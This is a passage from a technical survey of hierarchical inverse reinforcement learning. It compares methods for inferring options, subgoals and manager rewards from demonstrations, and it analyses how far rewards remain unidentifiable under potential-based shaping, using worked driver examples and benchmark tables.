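| With GAIL in place of AIRL | 2,574 ± 920 | 3,813 ± 713 | 80.2 ± 30.3 |

Removing directed information lowered the average score on every task, most clearly on the hopper. With only three training runs per method, the walker results overlap too much to show whether directed information helps there. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal also found that Directed-Info GAIL did worse than plain GAIL, contrary to the results of Sharma and colleagues. GAIL scored 3,623 on the hopper in Sharma and colleagues' paper but 535 in the paper by Jing and colleagues, who used only 1,000 steps of demonstration. Scores from different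 papers are therefore not comparable, even for methods and robots with the same names.

### Shared options across many tasks

In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023), each demonstration also has a task code that stays fixed while the options change. The method, MH-AIRL, adds a mutual-information term that makes it possible to infer the task code from the complete trajectory. Without that term, the policy could learn an average of all the tasks that doesn't depend on the code. The directed-information term works as in H-AIRL, but separately for each task. The demonstrations need no labels for tasks or options.

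In the kitchen test, human demonstrators had steered a robot through 24 sequences of four subtasks each, such as moving the kettle or opening a cabinet. In an ant test, each task had a different goal, which the ant had to reach through an intermediate point.

| | Kitchen | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 400 ± 0 | 1,593 ± 41 |
| MH-AIRL | 353 ± 15 | 1,531 ± 15 |
| MH-AIRL with GAIL in place of AIRL | 212 ± 25 | 1,065 ± 180 |
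| Option-GAIL | 205 ± 56 | 383 ± 14 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | 132 ± 53 | 328 ± 20 |
| H-AIRL | 84 ± 11 | 534 ± 41 |

Only the first two methods receive the task code, so the gap between them and the other three mostly reflects that extra information. Of those three, H-AIRL did best on the ant and worst in the kitchen.

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues also examined the options that MH-AIRL learned from demonstrations by an expert that reached 100 different goals by moving only horizontally or vertically. MH-AIRL found four options, and coloured plots of eight test runs show that each corresponds to one direction of travel. This is the closest any of these adversarial methods comes to a check against known structure, though it relies on inspecting the plots rather than on a measure of agreement. The options also represent directions rather than subgoals, so an "east" option does not identify the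 place the agent is trying to reach. When Chen, Tamboli and colleagues reused the four options in new mazes, a new agent learned much faster, but they transferred the worker policies rather than a reward.

These scores all date from 2018 to 2023 and come from small simulated tasks, so they are better evidence about the parts of each method than about what is possible now. The table shows what each method would give an observer trying to infer the expert's goals.

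| Work and method | Options | Output for each option | Separate manager reward | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, OCR-IRL | given | reward for states and actions | no | task scores with the option rewards merged |
| Henderson and colleagues, OptionGAN | inferred | policy and classifier-based reward for states | no | transfer scores |
| Sharma and colleagues, Directed-Info GAIL | inferred | policy | no | task scores and pictures of segments |
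| Venuto and colleagues, oIRL | inferred | policy, termination and reward for states | no | task scores with transferred policies |
| Jing and colleagues, Option-GAIL | inferred | policy | no | task scores and agreement with options the learner decoded |
| Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, H-AIRL | inferred | policy, with one joint reward for options and actions | no | task scores |
| Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, MH-AIRL | inferred | policy, with one joint reward that depends on the task | no | task scores and a match with known directions by eye |

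## Inferring what the manager wants and which subgoals it set

None of the methods described so far recovers a separate reward for the manager. Cundy and Filan infer the reward behind the manager's choices with Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of picking the best one.

Let $\theta$ be a candidate reward, and let $\mu_\theta(o \mid s)$ be the manager's Boltzmann policy over single actions and longer options under that reward. Adding up every sequence of options that could have produced the record gives

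$$P(\theta \mid \text{record}) \;\propto\; P(\theta) \sum_{o_1, o_2, \dots} \; \prod_k \mu_\theta(o_k \mid s_{(k)})\; c(o_k)$$

Here $s_{(k)}$ is the state in which option $o_k$ begins, and $c(o_k)$ is the probability that the option, once chosen, produces the recorded actions up to the next choice and then ends. In the experiments, the longer options are like well-practised skills, more reliable than the agent's choices between them. They follow either a fixed policy without errors or a Boltzmann policy with a higher rationality parameter.

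### A habit that looks like a preference

An observer who ignores such skills will misjudge the agent's expected penalty for each route. Suppose the direct road to the airport has ten junctions, and the road past the driver's workplace has twelve, eleven of them on the way to work. Each junction adds a penalty of 1. Where the driver picks every turn separately, wrong turns add another 0.3 per junction on average, but the driver knows the way to work so well that they make no mistakes on it. The direct road then has an average penalty of 13 and the detour 12.3, so the detour is better for this driver. An observer who doesn't know about the habit expects wrong turns all along the detour and estimates its penalty at 15.6.

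Now let the observer ask whether four junctions on the detour cost nothing, perhaps because the driver enjoys the view. With $\beta = 0.8$, and treating the ride as one choice between two roads, the driver takes the detour with these probabilities:

| | No free junctions | Four free junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Observer ignores the habit | 11% | 75% |
| Observer allows for the habit | 64% | 98% |

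Suppose the driver takes the detour on three rides out of five. The rides favour the four free junctions by 24 to 1 for the observer who ignores the habit, but favour no free junctions by 70 to 1 for the observer who allows for it. More rides in the same proportion would make both observers more certain, so extra data would not correct the first observer's mistake.

### The taxi test

Cundy and Filan found the same pattern in their taxi grid, where up to five of the 25 cells are free to enter. That allows 68,406 different rewards. Their figure of about 6.7 million appears to count each set of cells once for every order in which it can be listed. They simulated a driver with habitual routes and ran two algorithms on the driver's trajectories. The hierarchical algorithm, which was given the driver's options, continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of trajectories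 grew. Flat Bayesian IRL, which assumes that the driver chooses every move separately, assigned the true reward less and less probability.

They then withheld the options, so the algorithm had to infer the options and the reward together. It took random steps between pairs of a reward and an option set, favouring pairs that made the record more probable. After five trajectories, with $\beta$ set to its true value, the hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55. Flat Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03.

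The prior over options made this search much easier than it would be for a real driver. Each option drove without error to one of 16 cells near the landmarks, and the driver had at most three options, so there were only 697 possible sets. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies (the paper swaps the base and the exponent). Four moves and 25 cells alone give about $10^{15}$ policies, even before the observer considers sets of them. The test also used one true reward and a driver built to fit the model. The test shows that hierarchical inference can work when the observer already has a good idea of the possible habits.

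### Predicting targets in Wikispeedia

The second test used records of people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players start at one Wikipedia article and try to reach another in as few clicks as possible. Cundy and Filan modelled the player as receiving a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target. They added options for navigating to the $m$ articles that players visited most in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". To keep the problem manageable, they left out games in which a player used the back button and paths of more than 20 steps.

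The algorithm was given the first few clicks of a game and had to choose between the true target and a random page equally far from the player's current page. Guessing would be right half the time. The flat model averaged 62% accuracy and the hierarchical model 66%, about the same as an existing method that compares the articles' text. A method with hand-designed features did better than both.

The best fit had about 150 options. Including options halved the negative log-likelihood of the training games, but this can't be compared directly with the gain of four percentage points because the two measures respond differently to popular pages. An option for "Europe" makes a click towards Europe probable whatever the target is, so it improves the fit without helping to choose between two targets. Some of the better fit may also reflect the popularity of certain pages rather than players planning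 routes through them. A flat model with a bonus for popular pages would test this, but Cundy and Filan's comparison does not include one. Nobody asked the players which intermediate pages they had in mind, either.

### Adding up option sequences without listing them

To keep their list of option sequences manageable, Cundy and Filan consider dropping unlikely ones along the way, but warn that a poor model of the agent could make the observer drop the right one. The list is unnecessary if the set of options is fixed. The following recursion is not in their paper but follows from their assumptions.

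Number the actions from 1 to $T$, and let $c_o(i,j)$ be the probability that option $o$, started in $s_i$, produces the recorded actions up to $a_{j-1}$ and ends on arrival in $s_j$. Leaving out the transition probabilities as before,

$$c_o(i,j) = \prod_{t=i}^{j-1} \pi_o(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=i+1}^{j-1} \big(1-\psi_o(s_t)\big)\; \psi_o(s_j)$$

Let $A_j$ be the total probability of all option sequences that explain the record up to $s_j$ and have an option ending there. Then $A_1 = 1$, and

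$$A_j = \sum_{i<j} A_i \sum_o \mu_\theta(o \mid s_i)\, c_o(i,j)$$

The likelihood of the whole record is $A_{T+1}$. If the record might stop in the middle of an option, the observer replaces the last $\psi_o(s_{T+1})$ with 1.

This works because the agent's next choice depends only on its current state. All the sequences that end an option in $s_i$ have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities, so the observer can add up the sequences' probabilities before considering what comes next. If the agent remembered its last option and avoided repeating it, the observer would need a separate total for each possible last option.

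Suppose a driver goes north twice, arrives at work and then goes west. At each of the first two junctions, the driver chooses the single action "north" with probability 0.3 and the option "go to work" with probability 0.5. The first turn alone gives $A_2 = 0.3$, since "go to work" cannot end there. Three sequences lead to the workplace:

- "north" twice, with probability 0.09;
- "north" and then "go to work", with probability 0.15;
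- "go to work" from the start, with probability 0.5.

So $A_3 = 0.74$. If the driver then chooses "west" with probability 0.6, the total becomes $0.74 \times 0.6 = 0.444$, with no need to extend the three sequences one by one.

With five options and twenty actions, the segment recursion has 1,050 terms, while the full list would contain about $3 \times 10^{15}$ sequences if every option could produce every stretch of the record. When an option's ending depends only on the state, the earlier step-by-step recursion for $F_t(o)$ gives the same likelihood with even less computation. The segment recursion also covers options that end after a fixed number of steps.

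The observer still has to compute the agent's values for each candidate reward and option set. The recursion doesn't reduce the number of option sets, and Cundy and Filan consider that number too large for their search method when it has to find something like the 150 options in Wikispeedia.

### Subgoals as orders to the worker

A feudal worker's policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ takes the manager's order, the subgoal $g$, as an input. If the observer knows this policy and knows that one order was in force from time $t$ for $c$ steps, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each order:

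$$P(g \mid \text{window}) \;\propto\; \mu(g \mid s_t) \prod_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The prior $\mu(g \mid s_t)$ is the manager's policy. The transition probabilities cancel here too, so an outcome that the worker could not control is no evidence about the order. Suppose a driver turns towards the airport three times, and each time the police divert the car towards the stadium. Suppose also that the driver would make each of these turns with probability 0.9 under the order "airport" and 0.2 under "stadium", and that both orders are equally likely beforehand. The posterior probability of "airport" is then 99%, even though the car ends up at the stadium.

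An outside observer also needs a way to obtain the worker's policy. Research on goal recognition, which infers a single goal from part of a trajectory, offers one. *GRAIL* (2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations and scores how well each policy explains the recorded actions. It can therefore allow for habits that a perfect planner would not have. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) measures the distance between the recorded behaviour and each goal's policy, then converts smaller distances into higher probabilities. Both methods need a finite list of candidate goals. To use them on a manager's orders, the observer would also need to know when each order began and ended.

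### How HIRO changes old orders

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum et al., 2018) uses almost the same calculation for another purpose. Its system, HIRO, trains a manager and a worker together. Every $c$ steps, the manager sets a subgoal, which is a change in the robot's position and posture. The worker's reward at each step is minus its remaining distance from the target state. The manager learns from old records of which subgoals it set and what followed, but the worker changes as it learns, so the same subgoal might now lead to a different result.

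HIRO therefore replaces the old order with one that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions. The worker's actions include Gaussian noise during training, so up to a constant,

$$\log P(a_{t:t+c-1} \mid s_{t:t+c-1}, g) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \big\lVert a_i - m(s_i, g_i) \big\rVert^2$$

where $m(s_i,g_i)$ is the action the worker would take without noise. Because orders are relative to the robot's position, $g_i$ shrinks as the robot approaches the target, so that the target itself stays in the same place. HIRO scores ten candidates: the original order, the change that the robot actually achieved, and eight random orders centred on that change. It keeps the one with the highest score, which is Bayes' rule with equal priors on the ten candidates, reduced to its single best answer.

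For example, a robot at position 0 receives an order to reach position 6. Its first action is 3, but it slips and gets only to 2. Its second action is 2, which takes it to 4. At the time, the worker aimed to cover half the remaining distance at each step, but it has since learned to cover three-quarters. The table gives the log-probability, up to a constant, of the recorded actions under three possible orders.

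| Order | Worker at the time | Current worker |
|---|---|---|
| Position 6, the original order | 0 | −1.63 |
| Position 5, a random candidate | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| Position 4, the position reached | −1.00 | −0.13 |

HIRO uses the current worker, so it changes the subgoal from position 6 to position 4. To infer which subgoal the manager set, an observer has to use the worker as it was during the recording. This correctly favours position 6 here, but with equal priors its probability is only 47%, because two noisy actions are weak evidence. An animal that learns during a long recording would pose the same problem, since a model fitted to its late behaviour could assign the wrong subgoals to its early behaviour.

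Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot succeeded in 99% of attempts to walk through a maze, 92% of attempts to push a block out of the way, and 66% of attempts to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. Changing the manager's old subgoals clearly helped in both block tasks, but the system also did quite well in the easier tasks without this correction. In a task where the robot gathers apples, training the worker first and then freezing it worked better, which suggests that the correction is imperfect. These results measure how well the manager learns, not how accurately the method could recover unknown subgoals, because HIRO stores the original subgoal and overwrites it by design.

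### Treating the state reached as the subgoal

A simpler rule takes the state the worker reached as the subgoal. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule in a system called Hierarchical Actor-Critic. If the manager sets state A as the subgoal and the worker ends up in state B, the manager's training record lists B as the subgoal. The manager can then learn as though the worker were already perfect, and what it learns remains valid as the worker improves.

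For an observer, this rule assumes that the worker always succeeds. In the example with the police, it would give the order as "stadium". Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, state exactly when the rule is correct. They show that choosing the best new label for a trajectory $\tau$ is itself an IRL problem, with the solution

$$P(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(g)\, \exp\Big( \sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z(g) \Big)$$

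where $r_g$ is the reward for goal $g$, and $Z(g)$ makes the probabilities of all trajectories under that goal add up to 1. If missing the goal at the last step costs minus infinity and nothing else matters, the formula puts all the probability on the final state. With any finite penalty for failure, other goals remain possible.

The term $Z(g)$ keeps the inference from favouring goals just because they are easy to achieve. Suppose there are ten possible rides, equally likely before any reward is considered. Nine pass through the city centre, and one of these goes on to the pier. A driver told to visit the centre earns 3 for passing through it, and a driver told to visit the pier earns 2 for getting there. The ride to the pier earns more under "centre" than under "pier", but eight other rides also earn 3 under "centre", and dividing by $Z$ accounts for this. If the two orders have equal priors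 and the driver goes to the pier, there is an 80% chance that the order was "pier". HIRO needs no such term, because its Gaussian noise has the same spread under every order.

Evidence on which rule trains managers better is mixed. Levy and colleagues report that their system outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) found that HIRO's rule worked better than Levy and colleagues' rule in a U-shaped maze. Both comparisons measure success at the task, so neither shows which rule would recover a manager's real orders more accurately.

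Taking the state reached as the subgoal is still practical when the demonstrations are successful and the boundaries are clear. In *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026), people steer a robot arm by remote control. The system records the gripper's position whenever it opens or closes, and trains its upper level to predict the next such position. If an operator closed the gripper on empty air, the system would record that position as a subgoal too. For videos of human hands, Krishna and colleagues mark the boundaries themselves. They say that they supply the boundaries rather than discover them.

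### Detours as evidence of a subgoal

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, also assume that the agent reaches its subgoals, but they infer which of the places it visited were subgoals. In their setting, a warehouse worker has to deliver items to one of three destinations, and a hidden list says which items to collect on the way. The items are subgoals nested within the larger goal of reaching the destination. For a list $g_1, \dots, g_M$ that ends with the destination, the probability of a path is

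$$P(\text{path} \mid g_1,\dots,g_M) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} \; \prod_{t \,\in\, \text{leg } m} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_m)$$

if the path visits every subgoal in order, and zero otherwise. Each leg ends when the worker reaches the next subgoal, so a proposed list fixes the segmentation and there is no need to sum over boundaries.

A visit to an item on the shortest route is weak evidence that the item was on the list. If three equally short routes pass three different items, a worker without a list still passes a given item a third of the time. Eight visits out of eight would favour the item being on the list by about 6,600 to 1. A detour is far stronger evidence. In the model, each move lowers the reward by 2 and $\beta = 6$, so a worker with no reason to step sideways and back would prefer the direct move by odds of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion to one. These settings leave almost no room for habit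 or carelessness, so we would probably infer that Cundy and Filan's taxi driver had to stop at work.

Nakahashi and colleagues also use the fact that several paths can come from the same list. Their prior is the Chinese restaurant process from Michini and How's method, except that it groups whole paths instead of single actions. In the experiment, 29 adults looked at eight paths for each of 22 jobs and said how many lists there were and what was on them. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.973. A version that analysed every path separately reached 0.644, and a rule that put every collected item on the list reached 0.495.

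These correlations show that people reason about subgoals much as the model does, but they don't test whether people or the model are right about real workers. A second experiment came closer to testing accuracy by having a simulated helper use the model to guess which item a simulated worker still needed, then fetch it. After observing only a few paths, the helper was almost as useful as one that knew the true lists. The test favoured the model because the workers planned perfectly and followed lists of the kind it assumes.

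Cundy and Filan object that Nakahashi and colleagues build the hierarchy into the task, while real planners may impose it on themselves as a shortcut. Nakahashi and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that their upper level chooses lists with fixed probabilities and an efficient list is no more likely than a wasteful one. Like the switching in HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM, these choices are therefore not driven by a reward.

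### From uncertain orders to the manager's reward

To infer a reward for a feudal manager, the observer can treat each order as a Boltzmann choice and apply IRL to the orders. It is tempting to settle on the most probable order in each window first, but this exaggerates the evidence. Suppose a dispatcher who worries about fuel would order "petrol" with probability 0.7, and one who does not would order it with probability 0.2. Each orders "airport" otherwise. The driver's turns have a probability of 0.3 under "petrol" and 0.1 under "airport". An observer who settles on "petrol" finds that the window favours the worried dispatcher by 3.5 to 1. The correct comparison sums over both orders:

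$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.24}{0.14} \approx 1.7$$

After ten windows like this one, the observer who picks the best label each time has odds of about 276,000 to 1, but the evidence supports only 219 to 1. If the times of the orders are unknown, the recursion for $A_j$ computes the same sum over both orders and boundaries, with $g$ in place of $o$.

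The observer also has to know what the manager expects from the worker. A dispatcher whose driver always stops short might order him to a point beyond the one she wants, so an observer who considered only the order would infer the wrong goal. If the worker might also disobey, the observer has to work out whether it disobeyed or received a different order. Even when the observer knows every order, more than one reward can explain the manager's choices.

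## What remains ambiguous about the rewards when the segmentation is known

Even if the observer knows every option, when each one begins and ends, and the exact policies of the manager and the workers, the rewards are still not identifiable. This means that the observed behaviour does not uniquely determine them. Longer recordings from the same setting cannot help, because they would only improve estimates of policies that the observer already knows.

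### Payments that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change an agent's reward without changing its best policies, called potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ on states, called a potential, and pay the agent an extra $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ moves, the extra payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

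If the process never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the total depends only on where the agent started. A taxi driver gains reward for entering a district with a high potential and loses it on leaving, so no route becomes more attractive than before. If the process does end, as it does for a worker when its option ends, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains and can depend on the route.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. They assume entropy regularisation, which means that the agent receives a bonus for varied choices equal to a weight $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy. The best policy is then a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, and the values in it include future bonuses. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ on states.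 Exactly one reward produces that policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

This works because adding the discounted next value to both sides gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and the Boltzmann formula turns these Q-values back into $\pi$. Any two rewards in the family differ only by shaping, and no reward outside the family fits $\pi$.

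With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy provides $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free values, one for each state.

### The worker's exit value

Cao and colleagues do not consider options, but the same argument extends to them; the two-level formulas below are a derivation from their theorem, not a published result. Let $v_o(s)$ be the worker's value while option $o$ is in force, and $x_o(s)$ its exit value if the option ends in $s$. After each move, the option either continues or ends, so the next value is a mixture of the two:

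$$r_o(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi_o(a \mid s) + v_o(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \Big[ \big(1-\psi_o(s')\big)\, v_o(s') + \psi_o(s')\, x_o(s') \Big]$$

A matching reward exists for any choice of $v_o$ and $x_o$. A higher exit value at the subgoal requires a lower reward for the moves that reach it, and changing $v_o$ can spread the difference over earlier moves.

Suppose a driver with the option "petrol" passes a far junction and then a near junction before reaching the station, where the option ends. At each junction, the driver can go ahead or turn right, which leads round the block and back to the same junction. The driver goes ahead 90% of the time. Here $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Each row of the table fits this behaviour exactly.

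| Driver | Exit value of the station | Far junction, ahead | Far junction, right | Near junction, ahead | Near junction, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes circling | 0 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Values the station | 10 | 0 | −1.47 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Dislikes the station, enjoys the last block | −10 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 8.89 | −2.30 |

The driver who enjoys the last block gains 9 for driving to the station and loses 10 there, which cancels the gain because a loss of 10 is worth 9 one step earlier. The driver who dislikes circling has $v_o = 0$, so the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial answer always fits. H-AIRL recovers the same kind of reward for its two levels together.

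Options also change the usual rule that a reward is unique at best up to a constant. Adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't affect any decision in an endless process, but in an option that ends at the subgoal, it gives the worker an incentive to delay reaching the subgoal. The addition leaves the worker's decisions unchanged only if the exit value also rises by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

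### The manager's reward and the length of options

The same formula holds for the manager, with the discount factor $\gamma^\tau$ for an option of $\tau$ steps. With $\lambda_M = 1/\beta_M$ and any function $v_M$ on the states where the manager chooses,

$$R_M(s,o) = \lambda_M \log \mu(o \mid s) + v_M(s) - \sum_{s',\tau} \gamma^\tau\, p(s',\tau \mid s,o)\, v_M(s')$$

Here even a constant $v_M$ can matter. Suppose a dispatcher repeatedly chooses between a two-step job and a ten-step job, both ending back at the depot, and picks each half the time. Let $\lambda_M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If $v_M = 0$, both jobs have a reward of −0.69. If $v_M = 10$, the short job has a reward of 1.21 and the long one 5.82, because the long job's reward has to make up for a longer delay. The same choices are therefore consistent with equal rewards for the two jobs or a much higher reward for the long one.

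$R_M$ is also a total for the whole option, so even an observer who knew it exactly would not know which of the worker's steps had produced it.

To count the free values in a whole hierarchy, take a town of 25 junctions with four moves at each, and two options that can end anywhere:

| | Unknown | Fixed by the policies | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker rewards | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Exit values | 50 | 0 | 50 |
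| Manager rewards | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 300 | 175 | 125 |

In general, there is one free function for each option's value, one for each option's exit value, and one for the manager.

### Which predictions survive

The three petrol drivers behave identically as long as the roads and the option stay the same, so anyone who only wants to predict the next turn can use any row of the table. The rows also give the same predictions after some changes. If the city adds a toll of 1 to the last block, all three give an 89% chance that the driver will go ahead at the near junction, because a known addition to the reward doesn't affect the terms that cancel. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some forecasts, but not all, hold for every reward that fits.

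Changes to the roads, however, can make the drivers behave differently. Suppose roadworks send anyone who drives straight ahead at the near junction back to that junction, while the right turn now leads into the station. The driver who dislikes circling turns right 10% of the time, because this reward depends on the turn, not on where it leads. The driver who values the station turns right 56% of the time, and the one who enjoys the last block almost never turns right.

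This is consistent with the result of Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds for any road layout. Their shaping rewards depend on where the agent actually arrives, so they change when the roads change. The rewards in the table depend only on the junction and the turn, and they include shaping calculated from the old layout. The observer cannot remove the old layout's effect without knowing which part of each reward is shaping.

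Changes to the options cause the same problem for the manager. If a new road shortens the long job to two steps and the fees stay the same, the dispatcher with $v_M = 0$ still picks each job half the time, but the dispatcher with $v_M = 10$ picks the formerly long job 99% of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring the ambiguity by the loss it could cause in a particular use. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that fit, and $L(r,x)$ the loss from choosing plan $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. They choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss:

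$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

Copying the observed policy has zero loss for imitation in the same setting, whichever reward is true. For planning under new dynamics, $L$ is the difference between the best possible return and the return of the plan $x$, and even the most cautious plan may have a large worst-case loss. If it does, the observer needs more information or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Finding the worst-case loss for the intended use is more useful than only determining whether the reward is identifiable, because a reward can be ambiguous in ways that don't affect that use.

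### A second environment or discount factor

Cao and colleagues prove that two policies can determine the reward up to a constant if they come from the same reward under different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives its own formula for the reward, and setting the two formulas equal produces linear equations for the two value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that an observer can compute. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $I$ the identity matrix. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if

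$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

There are $2n$ unknown values, but the required rank is $2n-1$ because the rewards can be recovered only up to a constant. For three experts, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank $3n-1$.

If only the discount factor differs, the requirement is that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank $n-1$. In a town of two junctions where the driver can stay or cross over, the difference between the two matrices has rank 1, so observing a patient driver and an impatient one with the same tastes would determine the reward. If both actions had the same effect, the rank would be 0 and comparing the drivers would reveal nothing.

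Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for states with a component, such as the weather, that the agent cannot influence and that changes independently of the rest of the state. If the process never ends, a driver who hates rain makes the same turns as one who loves it, because no turn affects whether it rains.

The test also requires accurate transition probabilities, because small errors in them can change a matrix's rank. Cao and colleagues warn that a system close to failing the test will magnify errors in the estimated policies.

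For a worker, the exit values add further unknowns. In the petrol example, observing the driver before and after the roadworks would determine the near junction's rewards and the station's exit value, apart from the harmless shift of 1 per step and 10 at the exit. This works only if the exit value is the same both times, which might be true if it is a fixed prize for following orders but probably isn't if it is the value of the rest of the trip, because the same roadworks can affect later legs.

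### More experts in the same town

Watching less skilled drivers in an unchanged town is less useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers one perfect expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and trainees, and assumes a known limit on how much worse each weaker expert does. If a trainee takes a turn that the professional avoids and still does almost as well, that turn cannot be very bad. This can greatly reduce the set of rewards that fit, but it restricts only how much worse the avoided actions are, not the shaping term. If the expert follows a Boltzmann policy with known $\lambda$, its action probabilities already give the differences in value between actions, so weaker experts add little.

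### Known rewards and simpler forms

Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust also mention a related condition, that a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. Either condition gives one restriction per state, which is enough to remove the free function in an ordinary problem. But if the anchors are wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong even though the model still fits perfectly.

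In an option, anchors do not determine the exit value. Suppose circling the block has a reward of 0 at both junctions. The value of each junction must then be 23.03, but the reward $r$ for the last block and the exit value $x$ of the station only have to satisfy $r + 0.9x = 22.92$. To recover $r$, the observer must also know $x$. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction readers by Lee and colleagues in which it is reasonable to set the exit value to zero, because a reader who quits the serial for good receives nothing more from it. Zero is harder to justify for a driver, who finishes one leg and goes on to another.

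Another restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. In the petrol example, this leaves one free number, the exit value. If it is 0, the rewards are −2.79 at the far junction and −2.55 at the near one, and raising it by 10 raises both by 1. All these rewards predict that the driver will turn right 90% of the time after the roadworks, unlike any of the three drivers in the table. The restriction gives a single prediction only because it rules out a driver who simply likes going straight ahead. Cao and colleagues show that many policies have no reward of this form, so the observer can sometimes find out that the restriction is false.

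An option with a fixed number of steps gives more information, because the worker's choices can change as the deadline approaches. At the last step, the only future value is the exit value. If the exit value is known and the reward doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant, provided the available paths are varied enough. Seven steps are enough in one of their examples, where A leads to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. If the exit value is unknown, the advantage disappears, because adding any function $h(s)$ to the exit value and $h(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s')$ to the reward at every step leaves the policies unchanged.

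*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies rewards that change over time and looks for the one with the fewest changes. Its proof requires that if a constant reward can explain a stretch of behaviour with one exit value, a constant reward can also explain it with any other. The published argument adjusts the reward only at the last step of the stretch, which would make it no longer constant, but the shaping by $h$ just described gives the required result. That result also shows that preferring few changes does not by itself choose between shaped rewards within a stretch. The paper's assumption that nothing follows the final step does help, because it fixes the last exit value at zero. Since the paper's agent plans across changes of reward, the exit value of each earlier stretch is the value of the next stretch.

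Shehab and colleagues' other method assumes that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few unknown features. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time then has low rank, so the method searches for rewards that fit the policy and keep the rank low. They tested it on a simulated agent in a 25-cell grid whose interest in a home cell and a water cell varied over time. They inferred rewards in the open grid, then used them to predict behaviour after adding barriers or "sticky" cells that usually held the agent in place. The table gives log-likelihoods, where higher is better.

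| Prediction based on | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, without a reward | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward predicted almost as well as the true one. With barriers, the rewards from both older methods predicted worse than the old policy did. The low-rank reward was the only inferred reward that did better than the old policy in both changed grids. The low-rank assumption was correct here because the true rewards consisted of two features. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when the assumption is false.

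### Whether one shared reward helps

If both levels serve one reward, each option's behaviour reflects that reward with a different ending. This seems similar to observing several experts in different environments. The theorems of Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues cover agents with one level, so they do not settle how ambiguous the reward remains here, but a short derivation gives a partial answer.

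Under a shared reward, the manager's value for choosing an option is the worker's value for starting it. The manager's Boltzmann policy then links the two levels:

$$v_o(s) = v_M(s) + \lambda_M \log \mu(o \mid s)$$

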